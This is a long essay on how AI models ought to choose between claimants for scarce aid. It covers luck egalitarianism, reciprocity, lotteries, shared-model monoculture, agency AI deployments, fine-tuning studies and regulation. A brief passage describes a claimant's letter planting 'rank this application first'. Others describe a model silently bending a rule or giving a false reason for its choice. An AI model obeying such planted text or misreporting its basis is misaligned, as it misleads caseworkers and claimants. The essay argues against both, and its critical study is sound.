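Anderson argues against premise 2 with the case of an uninsured driver who causes a crash by making an illegal turn. The driver is on a respirator, and a court has found them at fault. Under the strictest version of luck egalitarianism, which Anderson attributes to Eric Rakowski, the driver has no claim of justice to further treatment. Under the same version, a post office could admit the guide dogs of people born blind but turn away those of people who lost their sight through their own bad driving. Anderson concludes that a theory with these results does not treat people with equal respect.

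Anderson's alternative is to guarantee every law-abiding citizen, for life, the things a person needs to live as an equal among others, including medical care. A driver whose negligence killed her own son may suffer far more from his death than from an untreated leg, but under this guarantee society owes her only treatment for the leg, not compensation for her grief.

Luck egalitarians have a good answer about the driver. They can keep the respirator on out of compassion and still say that the driver has no complaint of unfairness. Cohen presents their principle as a "weak" claim about what people should have equal amounts of, subject to whatever limits other values impose, and compassion could be one of these values. Crisp (2003) discusses an example of Larry Temkin's in which John is much worse off than Judy, through bad luck in one version and through his own choice in the other. Temkin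 thinks that a compassionate person would be concerned for John in both versions, though less inclined to help in the second, and concludes that fairness and compassion are separate reasons for giving.

That answer works less well for the rent fund. The hospital can treat the driver without turning anyone else away, but the charity has money for only one tenant. Compassion is a reason to help both, so the charity could easily end up using fault to decide who is evicted.

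Jonathan Wolff's *Fairness, Respect and the Egalitarian Ethos* (1998) raises a different objection, about what claimants have to reveal. To qualify for help as unlucky, someone who is out of work when jobs are plentiful has to convince an official that they tried hard and that nobody wanted them. Wolff thinks it demeaning to have to prove oneself a failure, and concludes that fairness and respect can conflict. Firth (2013), in *What's So Shameful about Shameful Revelations?*, replies that people are ashamed of lacking a quality only if they think they need it to have value as a person. In an ideal egalitarian society nobody would think this about marketable talents, so admitting to a lack of them would be no more shameful than giving one's height.

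Firth's reply is only about the ideal society, and it may well be right about that. But in today's society people do look down on the unemployed, and even more on drinkers. A tenant who asks a charity for help might have to disclose a violent childhood or a psychiatric diagnosis to whoever reads the file in order to be excused for drinking. Anderson adds that a system that rewards blamelessness encourages people to present themselves as helpless, because a sob story is easier to produce than useful work. Claimants can now have a language model write the story, which makes it even easier to produce.

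### Those who take should contribute if they can

1. The money for aid comes from other people's work.
2. People who take a share of it, could contribute something in return and refuse to do so take advantage of those who work.
3. This claimant is able to contribute and has had a fair opportunity.
4. So the claimant's aid may depend on a willingness to contribute.

Stuart White and Lawrence Mead both defend this principle, but they would apply it differently. White argues in *The Civic Minimum* (2003) that citizens who claim a generous share of what their society produces owe that society a decent productive contribution if it gives them fair enough opportunities. Mead, whose books did much to shape the American welfare reforms of the 1990s, treats work as an obligation of citizenship in *Beyond Entitlement* (1986). He wants employable people to face a work test from the day they ask for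 aid, and to receive generous help with child care and health care. Mead thinks the obligation applies in the United States as it is, but under White's condition about opportunity it might not bind someone to whom the labour market has offered almost nothing.

The best-known opponent, Philippe Van Parijs, argued that a state neutral between ways of life must support even able-bodied surfers who would rather not work. Anderson disagrees. She argues that an unconditional income would have to stay well below the lowest wage, or too few people would work, and would therefore be too small for struggling parents and disabled people. It could be much higher, she argues, if able-bodied people had to do something socially useful to receive it. So someone can object to judging people's past choices and still expect something of them now.

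In practice, most disputes are about premise 3. Officials can easily mistake someone who is depressed, or who cares for a parent all day, for someone who refuses to contribute. Anderson makes this complaint about luck egalitarians, who treat poverty from unpaid care as the result of a chosen way of life, even though children and the sick would die if nobody chose to provide that care. Defenders of reciprocity can count care as a contribution. They can also presume that claimants cannot do more until there is evidence that they can, as many benefit systems do for people with a doctor's certificate.

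The principle supports only part of what CARIN places under reciprocity. It is about what able people are willing to do, so it gives no reason to favour a tenant with eight years of contributions over a school-leaver with none who is looking for work. Rewarding past contributions needs a separate argument. Persad and colleagues would give some priority on this basis, but only to people who made a serious sacrifice and were hard to replace, such as past organ donors. Workers in a vaccine factory would not qualify, because they run little risk and others could do the job. Persad and colleagues also warn that looking into people's pasts can be slow, intrusive and demeaning.

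### Equal claims deserve equal chances

If both landlords insist on full payment, giving each tenant $550 would leave both families evicted, so in practice the charity can't divide the money. John Broome's theory of fairness deals with situations like this.

1. Fairness requires that equal claims receive equal treatment.
2. The two tenants have equal claims to the money.
3. The charity can't satisfy both claims, and giving the money to neither would waste it.
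4. A lottery treats the tenants equally in one respect, by giving each the same chance.
5. So the charity should hold a lottery.

For Broome, a claim is a reason to give someone a good, specifically a duty owed to that person. Fairness concerns how people with claims fare relative to one another. Piller explains in *Treating Broome Fairly* that, on this view, withholding the money from both tenants would be perfectly fair, and a lottery is only second best because one tenant still gets everything. The reason not to withhold the money is the good it would do. A lottery gives up some fairness for that good, but less than giving the money directly to one tenant would.

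Persad and colleagues add that lotteries are quick, hard to corrupt and require little information about anyone. Lotteries also stop a tiny difference between roughly equal candidates from deciding who gets aid, as it would if the charity paid in order of score. But a lottery ignores differences that matter. Persad and colleagues think it would be wrong to draw lots between someone who would gain 40 years of life and someone who would gain four months, so they want lotteries only as one part of a system that also considers age, prognosis and the number of lives saved.

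A critic will challenge premise 2, since Broome's theory doesn't fully explain what gives people claims. Broome mentions needs, rights and debts of gratitude among the possible sources. A luck egalitarian can therefore accept every other premise and say that the tenant who drank has a weaker claim. The theory then requires treating the tenants in proportion to the strength of their claims. With a single grant, that means a weighted lottery, with odds of perhaps 60 to 40.

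James Kirkpatrick and Nick Eastwood objected that nobody could work out such weights. Sharadin answers that this doesn't undermine Broome's account of what fairness requires. That seems right, since a requirement can be correct even if we can only meet it approximately. But the charity needs a number, and different caseworkers would produce different ones. If they can't defend 60 to 40 over 55 to 45 or 70 to 30, even odds have the advantage of not requiring anyone to make up a number.

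### Nobody can tell from a letter

1. What people deserve depends on how much control they really had.
2. A short text does not reveal how much control its writer had.
3. An allocator should not withhold aid on grounds that it can't establish.
4. So the allocator should ignore fault, even if fault matters in principle.

Even someone who believes in desert can accept this argument. It resembles Rawls's remark that how hard people try depends partly on their natural abilities and the alternatives open to them. Since nobody can separate out the part that is luck, he wrote, "the idea of rewarding desert is impracticable". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Bad Luck* likewise notes that a person's effort may be inseparable from their talent.

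Anderson illustrates how much an allocator would need to know with the case of a man who took up smoking as a soldier and now has lung cancer. A hospital form would list him only as a smoker of 30 years, but to decide whether he is responsible, officials would have to consider the pressure from other soldiers and from advertisers, how far cigarettes relieved the stress of combat, and what chances he had to stop after the war.

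Premise 3 is the natural one to dispute. Cohen asks why the right rate of reward should be zero, rather than something between zero and 100 per cent, if some effort deserves reward and we can't tell how much. Cohen thinks that control comes in degrees and that the response to it can too. For example, the more relevant information people had when they chose, the less they have to complain about.

Suppose a charity reads 100 letters from tenants who lost their jobs through drinking. 40 of them had real control and should get $500 less than the other 60, who did not. The charity can't tell from the letters which tenants had control, so it applies a middle rate and takes $200 off each. The total deduction is right, because 40 × $500 and 100 × $200 both come to $20,000, but each of the 60 gets $200 too little and each of the 40 gets $300 too much.

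A tax authority might accept errors like these because they are small and spread over many people. But when there is only one kidney or rent grant to give, a small deduction can move someone from first place to second, and the person in second place gets nothing. Cohen's reply is therefore better suited to dividing money than to choosing one recipient.

John Roemer has proposed a way to estimate how much control people had over their behavior. As Anderson describes it, the state would sort people into types by such things as sex, race, class, occupation and whether their parents smoked, then compare each smoker with others of the same type. Two people with lung cancer who had each smoked for the median time for their type would be entitled to equal help, even if one had smoked for eight years and the other for 25. Anderson objects that this holds different classes of citizens to different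 standards of responsibility. A language model that used this method would also have to treat race as relevant to blame, which most auditors would count as a failure.

The allocator could instead ask for more evidence. That weakens premise 2, but it brings back Wolff's problem, because the evidence that would excuse a tenant is often what the tenant least wants to disclose. Cohen jokes about an official who calls to say "I'm from the Ministry of Equality" and asks whether the householder is unusually happy. He treats such intrusion as a drawback to weigh against equality, but doesn't think it shows that egalitarians are trying to equalise the wrong thing.

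Judging people by deservingness also raises the question of whether anyone ever has the kind of control that blame requires. *The Metaphysical Case for Luck Egalitarianism* quotes Samuel Scheffler's charge that the theory draws much of its appeal from an implausible view of choice. Cohen concedes that the argument may land us "up to our necks in the free will problem", though he sees no reason to abandon it on that account. A charity doesn't have to wait for a solution, but it can't test judgments of fault the way it can test predictions. If a model predicts that a tenant will fall behind again, the charity can check a year later, but no later event will show whether the tenant could have stayed sober.

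### A liver, thirty days and a burning house

For decades, many transplant programmes would not put patients with alcohol-related liver disease on the waiting list until they had gone six months without drinking. Doctors gave the medical reasons that some livers recover without a transplant once the drinking stops, and that they expected patients who could abstain for six months to be less likely to drink again after a transplant. But blame was also part of the debate. Moss and Siegler knew of a report that these patients survived the first year after a transplant about as well as others, but still argued that they should have lower priority because they had failed to get treatment for their alcoholism.

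The two rationales lead to different rules. A hospital that cared about past fault would have no reason to lift the penalty after six months, since abstinence doesn't undo that fault. A waiting period makes sense only as a test of prognosis or of present effort. If it is a test of prognosis, the hospital should drop it when something else predicts a patient's outcome better, and be just as strict with other patients whose prospects are equally poor.

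Some patients also die before the six months are over. Mathurin and colleagues (2011), in *Early Liver Transplantation for Severe Alcoholic Hepatitis*, reported on 26 patients in France and Belgium who had not responded to drugs and received a liver without the usual wait. Six months later 77 per cent were alive, compared with 23 per cent of similar patients who had no transplant. Three of the 26 eventually drank again. The patients were strictly selected, so the result doesn't show that every such patient would do well, but it does show that the rule excluded some who would. Many programmes have since relaxed the rule.

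Suppose the tenant who lost the warehouse job through drinking has been sober for thirty days. Under the reciprocity argument, this could settle the matter in the tenant's favor if the tenant is also looking for work, because the argument concerns what people are willing to do now. The public would also give it a lot of weight. It counts for less under Cohen's test, because thirty sober days don't change the fact that the tenant could have avoided the arrears. But Cohen is also concerned with degrees of control, so one can still ask how far an addict's drinking is a choice at all. Under Broome's theory, sobriety matters only if it affects the strength of a claim.

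Persad and colleagues instead describe giving priority to patients who agree to improve their health as a way of saving resources for others. On that view, the thirty days would matter as evidence about the future. But it is weak evidence, because the letter is the only proof, and a claimant who has learned that "thirty days" helps can write it without having stopped.

The third case is a man who runs into a burning house to save a neighbour's child and injures his back so badly that he can't work. Because he knowingly took the risk, strict luck egalitarianism gives him no claim to aid, just as it gives none to a gambler. Anderson makes this point with firefighters, volunteer soldiers and people who give up work to care for relatives. Rakowski calls injuries in dangerous occupations "exemplary instances of option luck". Roemer, explaining Cohen's and Richard Arneson's position, says that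 society owes people no compensation for choosing a more self-sacrificing path.

Few people could accept that about the rescuer. A luck egalitarian can plausibly say that the community owes him something because he took the risk for its sake, but this appeals to reciprocity rather than luck. Persad and colleagues would probably count him among those whose serious sacrifice earns priority, and Broome counts a debt of gratitude as a possible source of a claim. The argument from ignorance also has little force here, since neighbours and a fire report can confirm what happened. The case matters for audits because the rescuer and the drunk driver both chose a risk, and a model that penalises control regardless of why the person took the risk would treat them alike.

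### When one model judges for every agency

All five arguments assume a single allocator. If one charity refuses a tenant, the tenant can normally apply to another, where the caseworker may judge the case differently. But if every charity in the city uses the same model with similar instructions, the second application may get the same result as the first. Researchers call this shared reliance on one model algorithmic monoculture.

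Suppose each agency wrongly refuses 10 per cent of eligible claimants. The table compares agencies whose errors are independent with agencies that share one model, which always gives the same answer to the same letter.

| Agencies the claimant tries | Refused by all, independent errors | Refused by all, shared model |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 10% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 10% |

No agency has become less accurate, but if 10,000 eligible claimants try all five, the shared model leads every agency to reject the same 1,000, whereas with independent errors probably nobody would be rejected by all five. *Picking on the Same Person* (Bommasani and colleagues, 2022) measures the problem by dividing the rate at which every system fails the same person by the rate expected if errors were independent. For two agencies that share a model, the figure in this example is 10 per cent divided by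 1 per cent, or 10. In the paper's experiments, systems trained on the same data reliably failed the same people more often, while results were mixed for systems built on the same underlying model.

The left-hand column makes caseworkers look better than they are because it assumes their errors are independent. Caseworkers in different offices read the same letter, go on the same training courses and share the same prejudices, so they tend to make the same errors. The effect of a shared model is the difference between its figure and the caseworkers' actual figure. Nobody has measured that difference for aid.

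Greater accuracy doesn't necessarily make up for the loss of independent judgments. In *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021) modelled firms that hire from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can do better by switching to a shared algorithm that is more accurate than its own evaluators, but once all the firms have switched, they can make worse hires overall because their judgments are no longer independent.

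Creel and Hellman (2022) explain in *The Algorithmic Leviathan* why this might be a moral problem as well as a statistical one. An employer who rejects people for a silly reason does them little harm if others are hiring, but the same reason applied across a whole sector can exclude them from work altogether. Deservingness judgments can do similar harm, because drinkers who are turned away by one charity can try another unless every charity in the city is equally hard on them.

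Using different models might not give agencies a real second opinion. Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, found that on one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. In the kidney cases, most models preferred a lottery, and Hosseini and colleagues report that individual models usually repeated their most common answer. People's answers varied more. If the models are right to prefer lotteries, this agreement is welcome, but agencies should not treat it as several independent views.

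A serious reply is that consistency is itself a form of fairness. Danish caseworkers in the same office often disagreed about whether to sanction the same man. If two identical tenants write to two offices and only one gets help, their equal claims have been treated unequally, which violates Broome's principle. Some people can also try a second office more easily than others. Persad and colleagues object to "first come, first served" because it favours people who are well informed, can travel quickly and don't have to arrange child care, and the same people are best placed to find a lenient office. A consistent error is also easier to discover, and an auditor who finds that a shared model misreads "thirty days sober" can have it corrected everywhere at once.

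The reply is sound when the model judges claims correctly. But treating all drinkers the same is unfair to them if their claims are as strong as those of the laid-off tenants who are always chosen over them. Consistency guarantees equal treatment only between people the model describes in the same way, and whether it groups the right people together is the original question about deservingness. The ignorance argument also becomes stronger with scale, because a caseworker's wrong guess about control denies a tenant one grant, while a shared model's wrong guess could deny the tenant every grant in the city.

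Lotteries are a partial solution. In *Scarce Resource Allocations That Rely on Machine Learning Should Be Randomized* (2024), Jain, Creel and Wilson argue that agencies should use some randomness when a model's scores decide who gets a scarce good, partly because the scores are uncertain and partly because they may not capture all of people's claims. If five agencies held separate draws that each gave every tenant a 50 per cent chance, each tenant would have about a 3 per cent chance of losing all five, and no type of claimant would lose everywhere. The agencies could still decide clear cases first and draw lots only among claimants whose scores are too close to separate.

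### Where the positions really differ

Much of the disagreement disappears if we assume we know everything about the two tenants. Suppose the one who drank had full control over their drinking, both are now looking for work, either would keep their home if given the $1,100, and only one can get it. Nobody can then object that a letter contains too little information, and the tenants don't differ in prognosis or reciprocity.

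The remaining question is whether a past choice weakens a present claim to something as basic as a home. A luck egalitarian says it does, and would give the laid-off tenant the money or at least better odds of getting it. Someone who shares Anderson's view says people don't lose their claim to the conditions of an equal life by choosing badly, so the tenants' claims are equal and a lottery is fair. Broome's theory is compatible with either answer. Better data would not settle the question, and a larger survey would settle it only for someone who already thinks the payers' opinion decides it.

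Anderson and Cohen also disagree about whether judging people is wrong even when the judgment is correct. Anderson thinks it is disrespectful for the state to judge how responsibly its citizens have lived. Cohen sees intrusion as a drawback that a less intrusive method could reduce. A model that inferred fault from a tenant's letter, without asking any questions, would remove much of what worries Cohen. Anderson's objection would still apply, and the tenant would have no chance to respond.

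The facts in real letters are uncertain, so the parties also have to decide whether it is worse to give the grant to a tenant who could have avoided the trouble or to refuse one who could not. People who see the fund as the donors' money will worry more about the first mistake, while those who see it as protection against losing a home will worry more about the second and will want much stronger evidence of fault than a paragraph in an appeal can provide.

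## What behaviour developers should aim for

In late 2026, American benefit and health agencies mostly use AI to check paperwork, not to choose between claimants like the two tenants. A caseworker or clinician usually makes the final decision, at least when it goes against the claimant. Judgments of deservingness can still affect a case earlier, for example when software picks which files get a second look or summarises a file for someone who won't read all of it.

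### Where agencies use AI now

About 36 million Americans receive food aid through the Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP). A 2025 federal law gives states a strong reason to check their cases more closely. Most states with a payment error rate of at least 6 per cent will eventually have to cover 5, 10 or 15 per cent of the cost of benefits, which the federal government used to pay in full. The national error rate was 10.62 per cent in fiscal year 2025, according to Blake's *SNAP Benefits Face an AI Shift*.

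Michigan's tool, MiCARA, uses AI and fixed rules to look for mistakes in a case before an eligibility specialist approves it. In three months it reviewed 17,500 cases and found $150,000 in potential errors, or less than $9 a case. The state has not disclosed how often the tool flags a correct case. It is also unclear whether a language model flags the cases. The tool runs on Google's Vertex AI, a platform for language models and other kinds of machine learning, and the department told reporters only that it does not process cases with "public-facing generative AI", according to States Newsroom's *Michigan's use of AI to process SNAP applications draws concerns* (2026). Nevada and West Virginia have both bought technology from the software company SAS that gives each case a risk score.

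Other tools do use language models. In May 2026 the non-profit Code for America (2026) announced that it was building tools for SNAP caseworkers with Anthropic's model Claude. One of them, the SNAP Policy Navigator, gives caseworkers access to federal, state and county guidance (StateScoop, 2026). Later tools may draft letters and help review eligibility documents (Government Technology, 2026). New Hampshire is working with Google's Gemini on how applicants for unemployment insurance submit their information, according to Axios' *States are embracing AI to help manage safety-net programs* (2026). Gizmodo reported that Nevada has planned to use a Google model in unemployment appeals. This would bring a language model much closer to the decision itself.

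Many adults on Medicaid, the public health insurance for people on low incomes, will soon have to show that they work or qualify for an exemption, and states must check their eligibility at least twice a year. Stanford Health Policy's *AI Could Ease Looming Medicaid Work-Requirement Rollout* (2026) reports that six state agencies have committed to using AI to handle the extra paperwork, which will be substantial, and 21 more are considering it. Michelle Mello and Himaja Nagireddy, whose analysis it describes, think language models are good at extracting facts from a scanned payslip or a doctor's handwritten notes. They are more worried about using AI to decide who counts as "medically frail", because that takes judgment.

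Medicare, which insures older and disabled people, began a trial called WISeR in six states in January 2026. Doctors there need advance approval for more than a dozen procedures, and technology companies review the requests. The *WISeR Participant Guide* (2026) from CMS, the agency that runs Medicare, refers to AI and machine learning without specifying language models. CMS wants automatic approvals wherever possible but requires a human clinician to review every denial, according to its *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*.

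| Programme | Language model? | What the software does | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Michigan food aid | Not disclosed | Flags possible errors | Eligibility specialist |
| Nevada food aid | Probably not | Scores the risk of error | Caseworker |
| SNAP Policy Navigator | Yes, Claude | Finds the relevant guidance | Caseworker |
| Medicaid work requirements | In some proposed uses | Could extract facts and approve clear cases | Depends on the state |
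| Medicare's WISeR trial | Not specified | Helps contractors review requests | Clinician for every denial |

A human decision-maker is only a partial safeguard if the agency gains more from refusing people than from paying them. The ACLU of Michigan points out in *Michigan's Concerning Use of AI to Assess SNAP Applications* (2026) that wrongly rejecting an applicant does not raise the error rate that determines a state's costs. Medicare's contractors receive a share of the savings on claims Medicare does not pay, although they lose that share if the patient wins on appeal and can face penalties for inaccurate decisions.

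The Medicare trial has gone badly in places. In February, CMS told the New Jersey contractor that 459 cases were awaiting a decision letter, some for as long as 23 days, when the limit was three. In March it questioned "denial patterns" in Washington State. Hanson notes in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings* that CMS's letters don't establish that anyone lost necessary care. But Lena Cohen (2026) describes other records that include reports of harm to patients in *New Records Reveal Problems with Medicare's AI Prior Authorization Experiment*.

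None of this shows that the software penalises people for seeming undeserving. Even if it ignores blame, it could still cause harm through backlogs and false alarms. Michigan's earlier unemployment system, MiDAS, wrongly accused about 40,000 people of fraud, partly because it treated any mismatch in the data as fraud. Developers should treat deservingness as one of several possible sources of error. The published audits provide little evidence about it in these programmes because they tested models that rate or rank people or divide aid among them, not models that flag cases.

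### Rules that already count blame and effort

The right behaviour depends on what the agency or charity has told the model to do. There are three settings:

- A written rule settles the case, such as a benefit for everyone below a certain income.
- A rule applies but leaves discretion, such as one that excuses people who left a job for "good cause".
- There is no rule, as when a donor pastes in two letters and asks which writer to help.

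Some written rules include criteria that people also use to judge deservingness, such as whether a person had control over their situation. SNAP can disqualify people who quit a job without good cause, and American unemployment insurance generally withholds benefits from them too.

English housing law also takes fault into account. Under the Housing Act 1996, people count as intentionally homeless if they deliberately did, or failed to do, something that made them lose a home they could reasonably have stayed in. If they have priority need, for example because they have children, the council must still give them advice and somewhere to stay for a while, but it doesn't owe them the main duty to secure housing. The Act makes an exception for people who acted in good faith without knowing a relevant fact. In the kidney cases, models made much more allowance for ignorance than the public did,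 so training a model to match the public could move it away from English law on this point.

Work requirements build reciprocity and present effort into eligibility rules. Under the new Medicaid rule, one way to qualify is to do 80 hours a month of work, community service or training. A childless adult who volunteers at a food bank for two eight-hour days a week does about 69 hours a month, 11 too few. A model would be making a deservingness judgment if it rounded up because the applicant seemed public-spirited, or if it refused to count the hours because volunteering isn't a real job.

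A model that applies such a rule faithfully will help to take aid away from people whom many readers would call deserving. Rahman (2026), in *167K Michiganders fell off SNAP since last summer*, reports that new work requirements and paperwork are making food aid harder to keep. Even so, a model should not bend the rule as caseworkers sometimes do. A caseworker who bends a rule for one family can explain the decision to a supervisor. A model that does so across a state changes the policy without a vote, and it could also bend the rule against claimants. If the rule is unjust, developers can refuse to supply the model for that purpose or legislators can change the rule, and either is better than having the model secretly apply a different one.

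Discretion is harder to hand over to a model. In *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026) ran Llama 3.1 on case notes from a large Canadian child welfare agency. The model could help staff see whether families were making progress towards agreed goals, such as learning to handle conflict without violence. It missed developments that took a social worker's judgment to recognise, where staff would have wanted support. Llama 3.1 is now old, and a newer model might do better. But even a model that noticed everything relevant would not have the authority to decide what counts as good cause.

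### Five targets and two rent appeals

Both tenants meet the rent fund's written criteria, so the criteria don't determine which one to help. Suppose again that each landlord insists on full payment, so the fund's $1,100 can save only one home. The table shows what a model would do under each of five targets.

| Target | What the model does | Who gets the $1,100 |
|---|---|---|
| Match public judgment | Puts the laid-off tenant first | The laid-off tenant |
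| Apply only the stated rule | Finds both eligible and reports that the rule does not choose between them | Nobody until the charity adds a tie-break |
| Ignore everything except need | Finds the same debt, deadline, children and savings | Nobody until the charity adds a tie-break |
| Hold a lottery between equal claims | Starts a random draw | Either tenant, with a 50 per cent chance each |
| Decline to rank | Sets out the facts and the options | Whomever the caseworker chooses |

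A charity that depends on small donations might reasonably want its model to match public judgment, since donors who dislike its choices can stop giving. But the public also rates some foreigners as less deserving, so a developer would need a standard other than public opinion to decide which of the public's judgments to copy. The public is also divided, and a model that always followed the majority in the kidney cases would give no weight to the views of the many people who preferred a lottery.

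Applying only the stated rule lets claimants predict the decision and challenge it. It also stops the model from adding a sobriety test to a fund that doesn't have one. But the rule doesn't always settle the choice, and here the eligibility criteria support both tenants equally. A model that has learned always to produce an answer might choose the laid-off tenant and cite those criteria as its reason. It should instead report that the criteria don't determine which tenant to choose.

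Allocating aid by need alone is close to what most people would want in an emergency department, but in a programme with a work requirement it would mean approving people whom the law excludes. A developer who chooses this target also has to define need precisely, because vague definitions have been associated with unstable rankings, and under some definitions, such as the VI-SPDAT's, heavy drinking could count in a tenant's favour.

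A lottery avoids any inquiry into the drinking, but it suits only claims that really are equal, which someone has to judge first. If one tenant faced eviction on Friday and the other in three months, a lottery would ignore an obvious difference in urgency. The model should not make the draw itself. Dickerson and colleagues cite research in which language models failed to randomise their moves in games such as rock-paper-scissors, and a model's output could describe a choice as random even if the model tends to favour the first name on a list. An ordinary random-number generator solves this, provided that the charity records each draw so nobody can repeat it until the preferred tenant wins.

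If the model declines to rank the claims, the decision stays with someone who can take responsibility for it. The model can tell the caseworker that the two claims match on every eligibility criterion, that the tenants lost their jobs for different reasons, and that the fund's rule does not mention those reasons. It could also suggest asking a landlord to accept instalments. This is useful when there are two letters, but a caseworker with 700 files still needs an order and may improvise one. A summary can also imply a ranking. If it opens with "repeatedly turned up drunk" for one tenant and "two young children" for the other, the caseworker will easily guess whom to favour, even though both tenants have two children.

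Developers should aim for different behaviour in each of the three settings. When a complete written rule covers the case, the model should apply it, including any condition about blame or effort, and disregard everything else about the claimant. When the rule contains a term that requires discretion, the model should collect the facts relevant to that term, show where each one appears in the file, and leave the judgment to the official. When there is no rule, the model should ask what the user wants the aid to achieve. If the user has no answer, it should set out the considerations and offer a lottery between claims that the user regards as equal.

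A donor giving away their own $100 is free to prefer a laid-off tenant and may find questions about distributive justice tiresome, so the model should help as soon as the donor expresses a preference. If the donor wants a quick ranking, the model can give one and name the criterion it used, such as "by eviction date", so that the donor can easily object. A public agency is in a different position because it owes its claimants reasons and many of them have nowhere else to go.

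A model can still usefully predict public judgment. A charity could ask how donors would probably react to helping the tenant who drank, and a good answer would describe the likely disagreement. That prediction should be separate from the decision about who gets the money.

### Can training produce these behaviours?

Fine-tuning, or further training on a set of examples, can change how models allocate aid. But the evidence so far covers training models to copy human choices, not training them to follow a rule or ignore a cue.

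Dickerson and colleagues used decisions from 132 people, who had each judged 40 pairs of kidney patients described by age, drinking and number of dependents. The team trained four small open models on each person's first 30 decisions, 3,960 in all, and tested them on the last ten. People had to choose a patient in one version of the task, while the other version also let them flip a coin. The table shows the percentage of human decisions that each model predicted correctly.

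| Model | Must choose, before | Must choose, after | Coin flip allowed, before | Coin flip allowed, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 54.3 | 69.3 | 40.9 | 57.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 56.9 | 73.6 | 45.9 | 59.4 |
| Qwen 3 14B | 58.0 | 76.7 | 45.2 | 65.8 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 56.1 | 72.1 | 41.4 | 56.4 |
| Decision tree | – | 77.6 | – | 64.4 |

Qwen improved the most, by 18.7 points when it had to choose and by 20.6 when it could flip a coin. But a decision tree, a simple set of if-then splits fitted to the same data, did about as well. The training seems to have taught the models how people weigh three numbers, and we can't tell from this whether the models would treat a long letter about rent the same way. The test decisions also came from the same 132 people as the training decisions, so the scores don't show how well the models would predict other people's decisions.

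Training increased the models' penalty for drinking. Before it, they chose the lighter drinker less often than people did, and afterwards about as often. This change is an improvement if a developer wants the models to match public judgment, but it makes them worse if the developer wants them to ignore blame.

None of the models flipped a coin before training. Afterwards they often did, but more than 60 per cent of their coin flips were in cases where people had chosen a patient, and they missed more than 75 per cent of the cases where people had flipped a coin. Dickerson and colleagues conclude that the models did not learn when indecision is appropriate. The figures are weaker evidence for this than they seem. If people flipped a coin at random in a quarter of cases, a model that also flipped at random, and equally often, would match their overall rate but still miss three-quarters of their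 coin flips. To judge how badly the models did, we would need to know how predictable people's indecision is.

Han and colleagues had less success when they fine-tuned two models on people's judgments about sharing pirate treasure. When asked whether a share was acceptable, Phi-4 improved by giving the most common human answer, without learning to tell fair shares from unfair ones. Gemma 3 27B's accuracy fell by more than 40 per cent on whether to swap shares with another pirate. Han and colleagues blame these failures on the small amount of human data. Their sampling may have contributed, because they set the temperature to zero where they could, which hides any range of views a model has learned.

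The way researchers score the models can reward this kind of imitation. In the kidney experiment with a lottery, people's answers were 67.6 per cent for Patient A, 3.2 per cent for Patient B and 29.2 per cent for the lottery. A model that always chose Patient A would match a randomly selected person 67.6 per cent of the time. A model that reproduced the public's range of views exactly, by giving each answer as often as people did, would match much less often:

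0.676² + 0.032² + 0.292² ≈ 0.54

The model that erases the minority view therefore scores more than 13 points higher on accuracy. A developer who wants a model to represent public disagreement should compare the whole distribution of its answers with the distribution of human answers. Han and colleagues also recommend reporting agreement separately for cases where people agree with one another and cases where they don't.

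Developers could more directly train a model to ignore a cue by giving it matched examples. The laid-off tenant and the tenant who drank would appear in otherwise identical files, with the same correct answer under the fund's rule. Other examples would apply a rule under which the reason for the job loss does count, so that the model learns to check the rule instead of always ignoring drinking. Developers would then have to test the model on cues and programmes absent from the training data to find out whether it had learned this in general. Neither study tried this approach.

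Instructions are an easier method, but they may work only partly, as Wong found when telling Gemini to ignore patients' addresses. An agency can also choose a standard of fairness without noticing, through the way it words the question. In the treasure cases, models asked whether a share was acceptable often checked whether it was proportional or envy-free, while models asked about a swap mostly considered their own gain.

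### What the developers and the law require

OpenAI and Anthropic each publish a document describing how their models should behave. In the December 2025 version of its Model Spec, OpenAI asks models to treat similar cases similarly. When models use discretion on a user's behalf, they should not discriminate by protected traits unless this is legal and fits the instructions, as when someone wants a female therapist. In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic lists fairness and the safety of vulnerable groups among many values for Claude to weigh. Anthropic also tells Claude not to help a business discriminate illegally against its users.

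Both documents give a lot of weight to the instructions of the business that deploys the model, so a charity's written criteria would normally guide the model's decisions. Under both, the model should also treat pasted-in text as information, not as a command. If a claimant's letter includes the sentence "rank this application first", the model should not obey it.

But neither document settles how a model should treat the two tenants. Drinking, gratitude and work history are not usually protected traits, and a rule to treat similar cases alike doesn't help until someone decides whether these cases are similar. Anthropic's protection against illegal discrimination covers users, but a claimant is usually a third party whose letter someone else has given to the model. Both companies could add a short instruction that if nobody has supplied a criterion for allocating scarce aid, the model should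 ask for one or state the one it is using.

Since October 2025, OpenAI's usage policies have barred customers from automating high-stakes decisions about housing, medical care and essential government services without human review. A caseworker could still approve the model's ranking without reading the letters.

The European Union's AI Act classes an AI system as high-risk if public authorities, or others acting for them, use it to evaluate eligibility for essential benefits and services, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Systems that triage emergency patients or set priorities for dispatching ambulances are also high-risk. The provider of a high-risk system must manage risks, check the quality of its data, document and log how the system works, and design it so that people can oversee it effectively. Public bodies must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights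 before using it, and people significantly affected by a decision based on its output can ask for an explanation of its role.

These duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed that year to postpone them to 2 December 2027 for benefits and emergency triage.

A private charity spending its own donations is not a public authority, so its rent fund would probably fall outside the Act's benefits category, even if its choices resemble a council's. The Act also exempts some systems that only do narrow or preparatory work, such as sorting documents, but not if they profile people. A tool that finds the relevant page of a policy manual might therefore be exempt, but one that scores claimants for their risk of fraud probably would not be.

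In the United States, federal guidance requires states to get approval before using machine-learning tools to assess SNAP benefits. States must explain how the tool will affect access to the programme, how they will monitor its accuracy, and how they can audit an individual action if someone appeals. In July 2026, the ACLU of Michigan asked the state for records that would show whether it had followed this process.

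### A test plan

The agency should start by listing the details that its rule allows to affect a decision. The list will differ between programmes.

| Detail in the file | Rent fund | US unemployment insurance | Main housing duty in England | Emergency triage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lost a job by turning up drunk | Ignore | Count as possible misconduct | Count only if a deliberate act led to the loss of the home | Ignore |
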